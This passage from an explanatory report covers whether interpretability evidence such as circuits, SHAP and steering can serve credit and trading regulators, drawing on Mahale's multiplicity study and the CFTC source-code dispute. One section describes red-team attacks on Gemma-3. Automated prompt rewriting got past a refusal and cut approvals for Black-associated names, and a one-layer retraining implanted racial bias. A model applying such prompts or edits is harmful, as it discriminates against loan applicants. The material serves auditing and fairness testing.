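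Until those arrive, a provider that documents its design choices and main factors has the stronger case. A supervisor who wanted evidence about the model's mechanism would have to explain what it would add and whether anyone could rely on it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) treats circuits as the obvious evidence for Annex IV and tests whether two competent analysts would file the same account of one model.

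## Would two analysts report the same mechanism?

Two validators who read the same scorecard will find the same dozen weights. A supervisor needs similar consistency in evidence about a neural network's mechanism, because it is unfair to make a bank answer a finding that depends on who made it. In August 2026 Mahale, a researcher at Hochschule Trier in Germany, ran thousands of defensible analyses of one language model and counted how often they led to the same statement in a technical file. Most pairs led to different statements. Mahale had no obvious wish to discredit the method, since Mahale's earlier paper, *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), presented software that finds circuits and explains them in plain language.

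### How an analyst finds a circuit

Mahale studied GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Asha and Tom went to the bank, Tom gave the form to", the model should continue with "Asha". To find the circuit behind this behaviour, an analyst usually works as follows:

1. Write many such sentences and a corrupted version of each. Replacing the second "Tom" with "Ravi", for example, leaves nothing in the sentence that favours "Asha" over "Tom".
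2. Draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and the small networks in each layer, and an edge joins two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, count 11,467 edges in Pythia-160m, a model of roughly the same size.
3. Run the model on both versions of a sentence and save the activations.
4. Run the original sentence again, but replace what passes along one edge with the value from the corrupted run. If the model's margin for "Asha" over "Tom" falls from 3.0 to 1.2, the edge mattered. If it falls to 2.9, the edge hardly mattered. Testing every edge this way is slow, so many analysts estimate the effects from gradients.
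5. Keep the edges with the largest effects, then run the model with only those edges intact and corrupted values everywhere else. If it still answers "Asha", those edges are a candidate circuit.

Most of these steps involve a choice that has no standard answer. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues note in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that measuring effects in logits or in probabilities can change which components look most important. Suppose cutting one edge lowers the logit margin on an easy sentence from 6 to 3, which lowers the probability of the right name from 99.8% to 95.3%. Cutting another edge lowers the margin on a hard sentence from 1 to −1, and the probability from 73% to 27%. The first edge has the larger effect on the margin, but the second has about ten times the effect on the probability. Neither measure is wrong, and an analyst of credit decisions would also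 have to choose between a measure that counts clear-cut applicants fully and one that mostly reflects borderline ones.

### Seven choices and a fixed rule

Mahale varied seven choices, including the evaluation metric, the objective that guides the search, the values that replace the removed edges, and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Combining the options gave 15,840 specifications, each a complete set of choices that an analyst might make. Mahale registered the plan before the main run, which guards against picking options because they make circuits look unstable.

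A published program then turned each circuit into a structured statement covering features such as the band of layers and the size of the circuit. A provider might file this kind of statement under Annex IV, though "general logic" in that annex probably means a system's design. The program always gives the same statement for the same circuit, so analysts couldn't disagree merely by choosing different words.

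Two figures measure the disagreement. If N analyses produce statements, and n of them produce a particular statement c, then

top share = largest n(c) / N

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(c) × (n(c) − 1) / (N × (N − 1)).

The flip rate is the chance that two analyses picked at random produce different statements. Suppose six of ten analyses produce "early layers" and four produce "late layers". The top share is 0.6. Of the 90 ordered pairs, 6 × 5 = 30 match on "early layers" and 4 × 3 = 12 match on "late layers", so the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or about 0.53.

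In Mahale's experiment, 7,561 of the 15,840 specifications yielded a statement. The flip rate was 73.2%, about what four equally common statements would produce, and the most common statement made up 41.1% of the total. The evaluation metric had more influence than any other choice, but the flip rate was still 59.4% among analyses that used the same metric. A regulator who prescribed only the metric would therefore remove less than a fifth of the disagreement.

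### What circuit size does to the result

Some of the disagreement concerned only the size of the circuit, which a supervisor has little reason to care about. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the average flip rate fell to 27.1%. That is a large improvement, but the rate varied widely with circuit size.

| Edges in circuit | Statements | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
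|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 20 | 489 | 33.8% | 66.2% |
| 50 | 519 | 46.4% | 73.1% |
| 100 | 242 | 57.9% | 65.8% |
| 200 | 199 | 51.2% | 63.7% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57.1% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

All the analyses agreed when circuits had 5,000 edges or more, but so did circuits made of random edges. A circuit that large probably covers so much of the model that the statement comes out the same whatever the analyst finds. Nearly nine-tenths of the equal-size pairs come from the smallest and largest circuits. For circuits of 20 to 2,000 edges, the figures in the table give a pooled flip rate of about 46%.

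In circuits of up to 200 edges, the discovered circuits agreed more often than random ones of the same size, which is evidence that the search finds something real in the model. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits agreed more often. This is probably because hundreds of random edges spread evenly across the layers and always produce the same statement, while the search concentrates on different places depending on its settings.

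The smallest circuits are doubtful evidence for a different reason, which is their low accuracy. Accuracy rose with circuit size, from 51% to 95%. If the test was a choice between two names, 51% is barely better than guessing, and few competent analysts would file a circuit that performed so badly. Yet a third of the statements came from ten-edge circuits. Requiring a minimum accuracy could exclude such circuits, but it might not reduce disagreement much, since analyses also disagreed about half the time on circuits of 1,000 and 2,000 edges.

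More than half of the specifications (52.3%) produced no statement, and the failure rate varied across evaluation metrics. The 73.2% therefore covers only the specifications that did produce one, and a different mix of metrics among them could have given a different figure. One of the seven search objectives documented in the software didn't run on the software's own standard task, which is a poor sign for tools that might produce evidence for regulators.

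### Different circuits, perhaps the same mechanism

Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a clear case of this in five Pythia models. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, and the researchers varied only how common the words were. They ran the same circuit search three times under each of five conditions in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

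The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and used different edges, so an analyst might have concluded that the models process rare words differently. But edges found only with rare words also helped with common words, and edges found only with common words helped with rare ones. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between rare-word and common-word inputs also did not disrupt the models. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished them.

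If the same were true of Mahale's circuits, most of the 73.2% would be a matter of description. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60.3% of examples, but much of that could be luck. Two unrelated circuits that are each right 80% of the time will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of examples. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

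kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, and the typical pair shared only 4% of their combined edges.

The two studies don't contradict each other, since Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, and the evidence is fairly good. But kappa depends on which examples the circuits get wrong, and two circuits could share the core of a mechanism yet fail on different examples because the analyst cut a different supporting part from each. Swapping internal values in Mahale's circuits would test more directly whether they are interchangeable.

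A more basic problem is that a behaviour may have more than one correct explanation. A network could compute the rule "A or B, but not both" by checking that at least one is true and then ruling out both, or by checking for A without B and for B without A. Both methods give the same outputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe an earlier exhaustive search of small networks trained on logical rules like this one. It found several circuits that made no errors, several valid interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network's internal behaviour. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

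### Larger models and harder tasks

Mahale tested one model on one task, and names this as the limitation most likely to change the numbers. The task, choosing between two names, is far simpler than judging a mortgage. Evidence from other models is mixed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched for circuits repeatedly on resampled data, using the same name task and two others. The circuits varied more in Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model, than in GPT-2 small. Across all models and tasks, two circuits from resampled data shared an average of 56% of their combined edges. That is far more than Mahale's 4%, as expected when only the data change.

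More encouragingly, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, and found that the overall algorithm stayed stable even as individual components changed. An analyst might therefore give the same account each time by describing the algorithm rather than listing the components, which would change.

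Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the experiment on Pythia-160m and specified what would count as a failure to replicate, but had not run the repeat when the August paper appeared. Pythia-160m is hardly larger than GPT-2 small, so the repeat would show whether the result holds for another type of model, but not at the size banks might use. An independent repeat is also desirable because Mahale worked alone, and the public plan and code should make one easier.

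### A test for filing a claim

Mahale proposes a test for anyone who wants to file a claim based on a circuit. The filer lists every choice that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. The filer then runs all the combinations. The claim passes if

top share ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the regulator's tolerance for disagreement. With a tolerance of 5%, at least 95% of the analyses must produce the same statement. The GPT-2 circuits would pass only if the regulator tolerated 58.9%. The filer must also report the flip rate, how many analyses failed under each option, and separate results for groups such as circuits of equal size.

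This test doesn't require a regulator to decide which metric or search method is correct, which few financial supervisors could do. It also gives the regulator a figure for one claim about one model, so they don't have to argue about whether interpretability is trustworthy in general.

But the filer draws up the list of choices. European law lets providers of credit scoring systems certify their own products, so a bank could list only the options that agree. The citations would keep out absurd options, but the bank could still omit inconvenient ones.

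The test also counts every listed option equally, even if some are much better than others. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) suggests a remedy. In its system for checking published research, one AI agent lists the possible choices and a separate agent rejects the invalid ones before anyone sees a result. The system then runs the remaining combinations. In three of the ten papers checked, the second agent rejected the paper's own main choice. The checks took hours and cost tens of dollars per paper, so a supervisor could afford to have someone other than the bank draw up the list.

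A vague statement can pass the test without giving the regulator any information, as the one from the largest circuits would. Mahale compared discovered circuits with random ones but didn't make that comparison part of the test. It should be, because if random edges would produce the same statement, the statement is no evidence about the mechanism.

A supervisor may not need to know where a circuit lies. Two analysts of Plus, the hypothetical model that refuses some applicants with maternity pay, might find different edges and report different layers. Both might still report that the model combines maternity pay with loan size before refusing, and a supervisor could check that claim with one invented application. Fair lending law is concerned with which facts a model uses, and Mahale's results don't show how often analysts would agree on that.

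### Would other evidence pass?

Post-hoc explanations can fail the same test. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and applicant. The runs differed mainly in the random sample of 100 past records that SHAP uses to fill in fields it treats as absent. On Give Me Some Credit, a public lending dataset, the leading factor differed between two runs on one neural network 42.9% of the time. This is a flip rate in Mahale's sense, and it arose even though the method was the same. On the smaller German Credit dataset, the same factor came first in about 96–97% of runs, which would pass with a tolerance of 5%.

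A lender can remove this randomness by using the same records every time, but it then has to defend its choice of records, much as it must defend the reference profile behind an adverse action notice. Consistent results can still be inaccurate. Summarising the past records as a few typical borrowers made SHAP's results much steadier, but in 78–90% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, the three leading factors differed substantially from those computed with all the records.

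Retraining adds another source of disagreement. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that across 50 models trained on the same breast cancer data, pairs of closely related measurements swapped places in SHAP's rankings 28–48% of the time. Each ranking could still be accurate for its own model. But a refused applicant who applied again after the lender retrained its model might receive a different main reason for refusal, even if their record had not changed.

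People don't reliably agree either. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) gave 164 teams of finance researchers the same trading data and the same six hypotheses. The median estimate was that market efficiency fell by 1.1% a year, but the middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points.

Mahale's measures apply to these teams if we treat each result as a statement that a trend was or wasn't statistically significant. For one hypothesis, only 6 of the 164 teams found a significant trend, so the top share was 158/164, or 96%, and the claim would pass with a tolerance of 5%. For another, 125 teams did, giving a top share of 76% and a flip rate of 36%. These statements had only two possible values, so agreement was easier than in Mahale's experiment.

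Two bank examiners might not report the same findings about the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal and state supervisors applied identical rules differently to the same bank. *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) found that examiners disagree about a bank's problems and about how much each should count. Their judgment of management quality accounts for nearly half of the weight in a bank's rating. Banks assigned a tougher examiner cut their lending for years.

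Yet the part of the rating left to examiners' discretion predicted a bank's later deterioration better than a simple model based on hard data. A strict rule against disagreement would have discarded that information. Modest limits on how examiners weigh subjective matters improved the predictions and reduced disagreement. This is a good argument for standardising some choices in circuit analysis without requiring near-unanimity.

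The comparison with examiners is limited because researchers could check the examiners' ratings against what later happened to the banks, whereas nothing that happens to a borrower will show whether "late layers" correctly describes a model. The closest equivalent would be to have analysts use their circuits to predict how the model will treat new applications, then run those applications through the model and count the errors. A supervisor could still trust analysts who disagreed about edges if their predictions were right.

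### Agreeing on a method

Peer review alone doesn't resolve these disagreements. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues argue that this kind of ambiguity is unacceptable in uses such as medical diagnosis and financial regulation.

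They call on researchers to develop auditing guidelines on a public platform, where anyone could add replications, failed results and criticisms at any time. A record would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. Their early suggestions include running a method on a randomised model to see whether it still produces a finding, reporting results on whole datasets instead of chosen examples, and trying several kinds of corrupted input. They also advise checking how often a sparse autoencoder's named feature misses cases it should catch, which is useful because autoencoders revealed no recognisable sign of race in the mortgage experiment.

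Lan and colleagues don't want their guidelines treated as a definitive checklist, and they say nobody should rely on an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice. That is sensible for a young field, but it leaves a supervisor with nothing to enforce for now. Two narrower suggestions are ready to use. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much a circuit changes when they resample the data, and Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the edges selected in most of the runs.

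A supervisor could also prescribe every setting, so that two examiners would file the same statement apart from random variation. A bank could then contest a finding by repeating the analysis. But the prescribed method might be bad. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from each component in it, including connections the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this overstated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. If a rule prescribed that test, every examiner could agree on a circuit that barely did the task.

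## The American proposal to open trading algorithms to inspection

A supervisor needs access to a model before it can check anyone's account of how the model works. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, proposed a standing right to inspect the source code of trading firms' algorithms, which is the set of instructions that programmers write. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2020 after a dispute that was mostly about property, security and legal process.

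### What firms had to keep

By 2015, software accounted for more than 70% of futures trading, according to *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Proposed Rule on Automated Trading* (Massad, 2015). Roughly 35% of trading came from firms that connected directly to an exchange and weren't registered with the CFTC. In 2012, a software coding error cost the securities firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

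The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015) was mainly meant to prevent such accidents. It proposed limits on the size, price and frequency of orders. It also required firms to test their code before using it, run it on historical data, and have trained staff watch it trade. One clause required each firm to keep a repository of all the code it used in live trading, with a record of who made each material change, when, and why.

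That clause placed the code under an existing record-keeping rule. A law firm's note on LexBlog explained that the rule opens a firm's records to any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department, and that the firm must produce them promptly. Staff wouldn't have needed a subpoena, a formal legal demand that the recipient can challenge.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, considered this the proposal's most important provision. It argued that regulators can't reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone. For example, American law bans spoofing, which is placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. Suppose a program offers 500 contracts for sale, which pushes the price down, then buys 10 contracts cheaply and cancels the offer. A trader who had changed their mind could leave the same record. A regulator might infer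 intent if the pattern recurred hundreds of times, but an instruction in the code to cancel the offer as soon as the purchase went through would be much more direct evidence.

### The 2016 supplement

Many firms objected, and in November 2016 the Commission voted 2–1 to publish a supplement revising the proposal, according to WatersTechnology's *CFTC Pushes Forward with Reg AT, Source Code Provision as Giancarlo Dissents*. In the supplement, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), the CFTC said it had never intended to collect everyone's code or store it centrally.

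| | 2015 proposal | 2016 supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Possibly thousands, by some commenters' estimates | About 120, chosen by trading volume |
| Records | Source code and a history of changes | Source code, plus any change records and activity logs the firm normally creates, all kept for five years |
| Who could authorise access | Staff of the CFTC or the Justice Department | Only the commissioners, by a vote |
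| Form of demand | An ordinary request for records | A subpoena or a "special call" |
| Software from vendors | No separate provision | The vendor certifies that it follows the rules and the firm checks, but the firm must still ensure that the code is produced |

A special call lets CFTC staff demand records for market oversight. The CFTC typically uses subpoenas to investigate possible violations, and it wanted another way to get code when staff needed to understand a sudden price collapse but didn't yet suspect anyone of a violation.

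The supplement defined source code broadly, to include scripts, formulas, logic built into chips, and "the configuration files and parameters used to carry out the trading". The definition didn't cover the code of general-purpose programs such as Excel, even if a trader had used one to develop an algorithm.

### The objections and the replies

J. Christopher Giancarlo, the commissioner who voted against the supplement, had objected to the source code clause from the start. In his *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2015), he pointed out that ordinary records show what a firm holds or has held, while its code shows what it will buy or sell when particular events occur. A competitor who obtained the code could therefore anticipate the firm's trades.

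Giancarlo (2016) also doubted that the government could keep the code safe. In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Supplemental Notice*, he cited the theft of 21.5 million personnel records from a federal agency. A former employee of the OCC, which supervises national banks, had also copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives and couldn't find the drives when the agency asked for them back.

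The CFTC replied that federal law already bars its staff from disclosing trade secrets, with penalties that include prison, and that staff could inspect code at the firm's offices or on computers with no network connection. But these precautions were optional, and Giancarlo wanted the rule to guarantee them and to require the CFTC to return the code afterwards. His request was reasonable and would have placed little burden on the agency.

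The disagreement over subpoenas was harder to resolve. Giancarlo noted that the CFTC could already subpoena source code, and that a firm could contest the subpoena's scope and timing. A special call would remove that protection without saving time, because it needed the same vote as a subpoena. Giancarlo also warned that oversight staff could pass the code to enforcement staff, who would then never need a subpoena.

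Massad (2016), in *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Approval of Supplemental Proposal*, replied that code was equivalent to the records human traders had kept for years. CFTC staff could inspect those records without a subpoena or a vote, even when they revealed a trading strategy. The supplement therefore gave automated traders more protection than human ones, and Massad saw no reason to let anyone "hide behind their machines".

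Massad had the better argument on consistency, but the CFTC had little evidence that it needed the new power. According to The Risk Desk (2016), a trade newsletter, Giancarlo established at the November meeting that the agency's market oversight division had never sought access to source code.

Some commenters doubted that regulators could understand the code or afford the staff to review it. Others pointed out that regulators often can't explain a trade from the code alone, because the cause may be a burst of market data or a changed setting. Participants at a CFTC roundtable suggested that activity logs would help, and the agency added them to the supplement. TT, a trading software company, argued that testing should focus on a system's output, and that the CFTC could understand how the technology worked without seeing the code.

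TT's customers couldn't see its code either. The proposal would have made firms that bought software from vendors responsible for producing code they had never had, and vendors had already said they wouldn't release it.

### Withdrawal and replacement

The Commission withdrew both versions in 2020 by a vote of 3–2, after receiving 100 letters over three rounds of comments. In the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), it also decided not to pursue any proposal that would force firms to disclose source code without a subpoena. Commissioner Brian Quintenz, who voted to withdraw, called the earlier plan for access "likely unconstitutional", but no court ruled on it.

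The two dissenters didn't defend the source code clause. Dan Berkovitz conceded that parts of the proposal "may have been a bridge too far", and Rostin Behnam argued that dislike of a few ideas was no reason to discard the rest. The discarded parts also included a duty to preserve code. The Managed Funds Association, which had opposed a mandatory repository, supported a requirement to keep code and records of changes. That requirement would have made subpoenas more useful, because a firm can't produce code it has deleted.

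In December 2020 the Commission adopted a replacement by a vote of 4–1, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) requires exchanges to have rules for traders that prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, to apply risk controls to every electronic order before it trades, and to tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. It affects trading firms only through the exchanges' rules and controls.

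Behnam complained that the principles were three sentences long, while the original proposal had more than six pages of rules, and asked whether they did more than create "a box to check". The CFTC believed that exchanges were already dealing with most, if not all, of the risks. When critics called the principles unenforceable, it pointed to a 2019 case in which it had penalised a clearing house for breaching similar ones. In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, Berkovitz (2020) supported the final rule as "an incremental step".

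Controlling outputs is a sensible way to prevent disruptions. If an exchange caps orders at 500 contracts and a faulty program tries to sell 50,000, the exchange can block the order without knowing what went wrong. Reading Knight Capital's code might not have prevented its loss, because the failures regulators later identified included poor controls on how the firm tested and installed new code. But a limit on order size wouldn't stop the spoofing program, because each of its orders is normal on its own.

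### The European rule

The EU regulates algorithmic trading under MiFID II, its main law on investment firms, and relies more on what firms report about their systems. Article 17 lets a national authority demand, once or at regular intervals, a description of a firm's trading strategies, the parameters or limits on its system, its main controls, and details of its testing. The article doesn't mention source code, but it also lets the authority request further information about a firm's systems.

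The more detailed rules cover the people who run the algorithms. Under *General Organisational Requirements*, a firm must employ enough staff with technical knowledge of its algorithms, its trading strategies, and how it tests and monitors its systems. The draft standards that the CFTC summarised in 2015 also required an annual validation report and a record of each material software change, including who made it and who approved it. This record is close to the change history the CFTC wanted, but it does not come with a standing right to inspect the code. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, gives national authorities further guidance on governance, testing and outsourcing in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

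This approach avoids much of the dispute over trade secrets because a description reveals less than the code, but it depends on the firm describing its system correctly. A firm might report that its program buys when the average price over the past hour rises above the average for the day. An authority could check this against the code if it had access, but would otherwise have to rely on trading records and tests.

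A firm that uses a neural network may not itself know the strategy in those terms. It can describe the training data, what it trained the network to predict, and the limits it places on orders. Any further account of why the network buys would be an interpretation that the firm would also have to check.

### From source code to weights

Source code states a rule that a reader can follow, whereas a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. The hypothetical credit models Plain and Plus show the difference. Let P be 1 if an applicant's bank statement shows maternity pay, and let L be 1 if the loan exceeds 90% of the property's price. Otherwise each is 0. Both models could contain the line

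risk score = base score + w × max(0, P + L − 1).

The term max(0, P + L − 1) is a simple artificial neuron that equals 1 only when both conditions hold. In Plain, w is 0, so the neuron has no effect. In Plus, w is 100, which is enough to refuse any applicant who meets both conditions. An inspector who read only the code would find the two models identical, because the software loads w from a separate file.

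The 2016 supplement would probably have covered that file, since its definition of source code included parameters. The EU AI Act's last-resort power to see source code probably wouldn't cover it. An inspector could settle the matter by opening the file if it held a single labelled weight, but would learn almost nothing from Gemma-3-12B's 12 billion unlabelled weights without a method for interpreting them.

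Trading code can be hard to read too, as the commenters said, but a regulator can hire programmers to read it. Programmers also write code for a purpose, and the CFTC wanted firms to record the purpose of every material change. No one chooses a network's weights individually. If a bank retrained its network, it might record the change as "updated with this year's loans", but no one could give a reason for each of the millions of changes to the weights.

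A right to inspect weights is therefore mainly a right to experiment on them, for example by calculating gradients, altering activations or retraining a copy. A rule that granted access would also have to specify which experiments count as evidence and which results would put a bank in breach. Mahale's competing circuits show how much an examiner's conclusion can depend on those choices.

The duty to preserve records carries over much better. At two bytes per weight, 12 billion weights take up 24 gigabytes. If a bank kept that file with the software, the settings and each application, an examiner could rerun a refusal from two years earlier, remove the maternity pay and see whether the decision changed. The examiner wouldn't need to interpret the weights, and could return to the same file when better methods existed. But a 24-gigabyte file fits on a thumb drive, so Giancarlo's security concerns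 would apply at least as strongly.

Under the supplement, a trading firm could have met its duty by making sure that its vendor produced the records. A bank that rents its model can't keep the weights, but its contract could similarly require the vendor to preserve each version the bank used and show it directly to the supervisor.

Banks already open confidential records to examiners, so the objection about subpoenas would be weaker for them than it was for trading firms, many of which had never registered with the CFTC. But deciding when to inspect would be harder. The CFTC expected to ask for code after visible events such as unusual trading or a market disruption. Wrongful refusals cause no such event, so a bank supervisor would have to choose which models to inspect based on complaints, output tests or the importance of the models' decisions.

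## Proposals to require evidence about internals

A bank that gave a supervisor access to its model would still need to know what it had to prove. Tripathy and Buckmann propose testing a model's internals as well as its outputs, and Sengupta and colleagues want developers to design models for inspection. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 for using models simple enough for people to understand. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) would instead let banks use some models that nobody can fully explain, as long as other safeguards limit the damage. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published the paper.

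Written as rules, the proposals look like this:

| Proposal | Who must show what | To whom | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-layer testing | The vendor shows that adding demographic vectors to the model's activations doesn't systematically change decisions | The regulator | A systematic change, with no stated limit on its size or on the strength of the push |
| Robustness | The vendor or lender shows that decisions stay fair under hostile prompts, retraining and updates | The regulator | Not stated |
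| Interpretability by design | The developer builds in logs and traceable components, and shows which components produced a decision | Outside auditors, certifiers, insurers and buyers, as well as regulators | No general pass mark |
| Readable models | The lender shows that a person can follow the whole model | The supervisor | Using an opaque model where a readable one would do |
| Other safeguards | The bank shows that it has assessed and controlled the risks of a model it can't fully explain | The supervisor | Weak safeguards, or use in an area closed to complex models |

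The gaps in the last column are serious, because a bank can't contest a failure that no one has defined.

### Testing internals alongside outputs

Dual-layer testing starts with an ordinary output audit. The vendor then adds difference vectors for race, sex and age to the model's activations at the layers that most affect decisions. A model can pass the audit but fail the second test, as Gemma-3-12B did in the mortgage experiment.

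The robustness requirement grew out of two attacks on Gemma-3. In one, a second language model repeatedly rewrote Gemma-3's instructions to find wording that would lower approvals for Black-associated names while leaving approvals for White-associated names about the same. Tripathy and Buckmann ran this search four times and tested the prompt selected in each run on 500 new pairs of applications.

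| What the winning prompt favoured | White-name approvals | Black-name approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Names and regional markers like those of successful past borrowers | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| Names that seem to fit the applicant's area | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| Conventional careers and addresses | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Files that feel familiar | 19.6% | 17.8% |

Gemma-3 refused a direct request to deny Black applicants, but none of these prompts mentioned race. The two that produced the largest gaps told the model to judge applicants partly by name, which a compliance officer would notice. The prompt about careers is more worrying because a bank might write something similar in good faith, and under it the Black-name applications were half as likely to succeed.

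No vendor could prove that a model resists every possible prompt, so a workable rule would have to specify which prompts to try. The instructions a lender's staff have used or drafted would be a good start.

In the other attack, the researchers made the 12-billion-weight model favour White-associated names by retraining 5,888 numbers in a single layer. They used 500 pairs of applications and less than a dollar's worth of computing. Nearly any language model would fail a test like this, so it makes more sense to require whoever can change the model to record each change and repeat the output audit after it.

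### A worked examination

Suppose a supervisor applies dual-layer testing to a mortgage model that has passed its output audit. The examiner reruns 100 approved applications, adding a demographic vector to the model's activations at one layer. This vector is the average difference between the activations for two groups of names. The model now denies 40 of the applications.

When the examiner tries random vectors of the same length, they produce an average of 35 flips, because any large push disrupts the model. Only the difference of 5 between the 40 flips and that average is evidence about race.

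Whether 5 is a lot depends on how much the random vectors vary. Suppose the examiner tries 199 of them and k of them flip at least 40 approvals. The chance that an arbitrary direction would flip as many as the demographic one is then about

p = (k + 1) / 200.

If k is 23, p is 12% and the examiner has found nothing unusual. If k is 0, p is 0.5% and the demographic direction probably has a small effect of its own. Testing more applications would measure each vector's effect more precisely but wouldn't reduce the real variation between random vectors.

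Random vectors are also a weak control, because most of them don't correspond to anything the model normally computes. The examiner should also compute a vector from the difference between two groups of names from the same race, and scale it to the same length. If that vector flips 39 approvals, the model is sensitive to names in general, and the evidence for an effect specific to race is weak.

The result also depends on the strength of the push. Here are some invented figures for one model, where a strength of 1 equals the average difference between the two groups:

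| Strength | Flips, demographic vector | Flips, random vectors (average) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| 40 | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| 80 | 97 | 96 | 1 |

If the rule fails a model when the difference exceeds 10, this model fails at a strength of 10 and passes at the other three. A bank that could choose the strength would choose 80, where any vector disrupts nearly every decision, so a model with a real sensitivity to race would pass. A rule that ignored the random vectors and allowed no more than 20 flips would fail some sound models. At a strength of 40, random vectors flip 35 decisions, so the rule would fail a model that reacted to the demographic vector exactly as it did to random ones.

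To choose a sensible strength, the examiner could run the same applications under the lender's last ten sets of instructions and measure how far the activations move along the demographic direction. If the largest movement were three times the average difference between the groups, a strength of 3 would be easy to defend, but 40 would not.

The layer matters too. Steering worked best in Gemma-3's middle layers but in Qwen2.5's later ones, so a rule that fixed one late layer for every model could pass a biased model that resembled Gemma-3. Trying every layer and reporting the worst result causes false alarms instead. Tripathy and Buckmann steered at 24 layers. If each test had a 5% chance of failing a sound model, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be

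1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 71%.

Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so the real figure would be lower. A better method is to use a factor that ought to affect decisions to choose the layer. The examiner could use a separate set of applications to find the layer where a push toward lower credit scores changes the most decisions, and then test race at that layer.

Before running the test, the examiner should write down the strength and direction of the push, the layer, the threshold and the names. The bank needn't see this plan until afterwards, when it could repeat the test and contest the result.

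A bad model can pass even a careful examination. For example, the hypothetical model that refuses applicants who combine maternity pay with a large loan would probably pass, because the examiner would test vectors for race, sex and age. A failure is a better reason to run more output tests than to impose a penalty.

### Building models to be inspected

Sengupta and colleagues would start earlier, at the design stage. They want developers to build models from separate modules, limit how many unrelated things each component represents, and keep a permanent log that traces every decision to the components behind it. Their plan relies heavily on private parties. A certifier could repeat a standard set of interventions on each new version, an insurer could price the risk of failure, and a bank could require traceability in its vendor contracts.

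The contract is the most practical of these ideas, because it needs no new law and a vendor that wants the sale has a reason to agree. But the bank would have to specify what it was buying. In one of the paper's examples, an auditor verifies that "bias detection circuits activate appropriately across demographic groups". Nobody has shown that mortgage models contain such circuits, and the contract would have to define "appropriately" numerically. A log that traced refusals to circuits would also require analysts to agree about the circuits, which they often failed to do in Mahale's test.

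Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that their design constraints could make models less capable, and that the necessary tools, training and institutions don't yet exist at scale. They suggest starting with pilot audits of medium-sized open models.

Staff at financial firms have tried some of the methods, mostly on small models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024), at the card company Discover, tested GPT-2 small, the model that Mahale later studied. They gave it prompts about possible breaches of fair lending law and looked for the attention heads that helped or hindered the right answer. Tatsat and Shater, at Barclays, later did much the same with short financial sentences. In one, a company's revenue grows steadily and the model has to predict that its share price will "increase".

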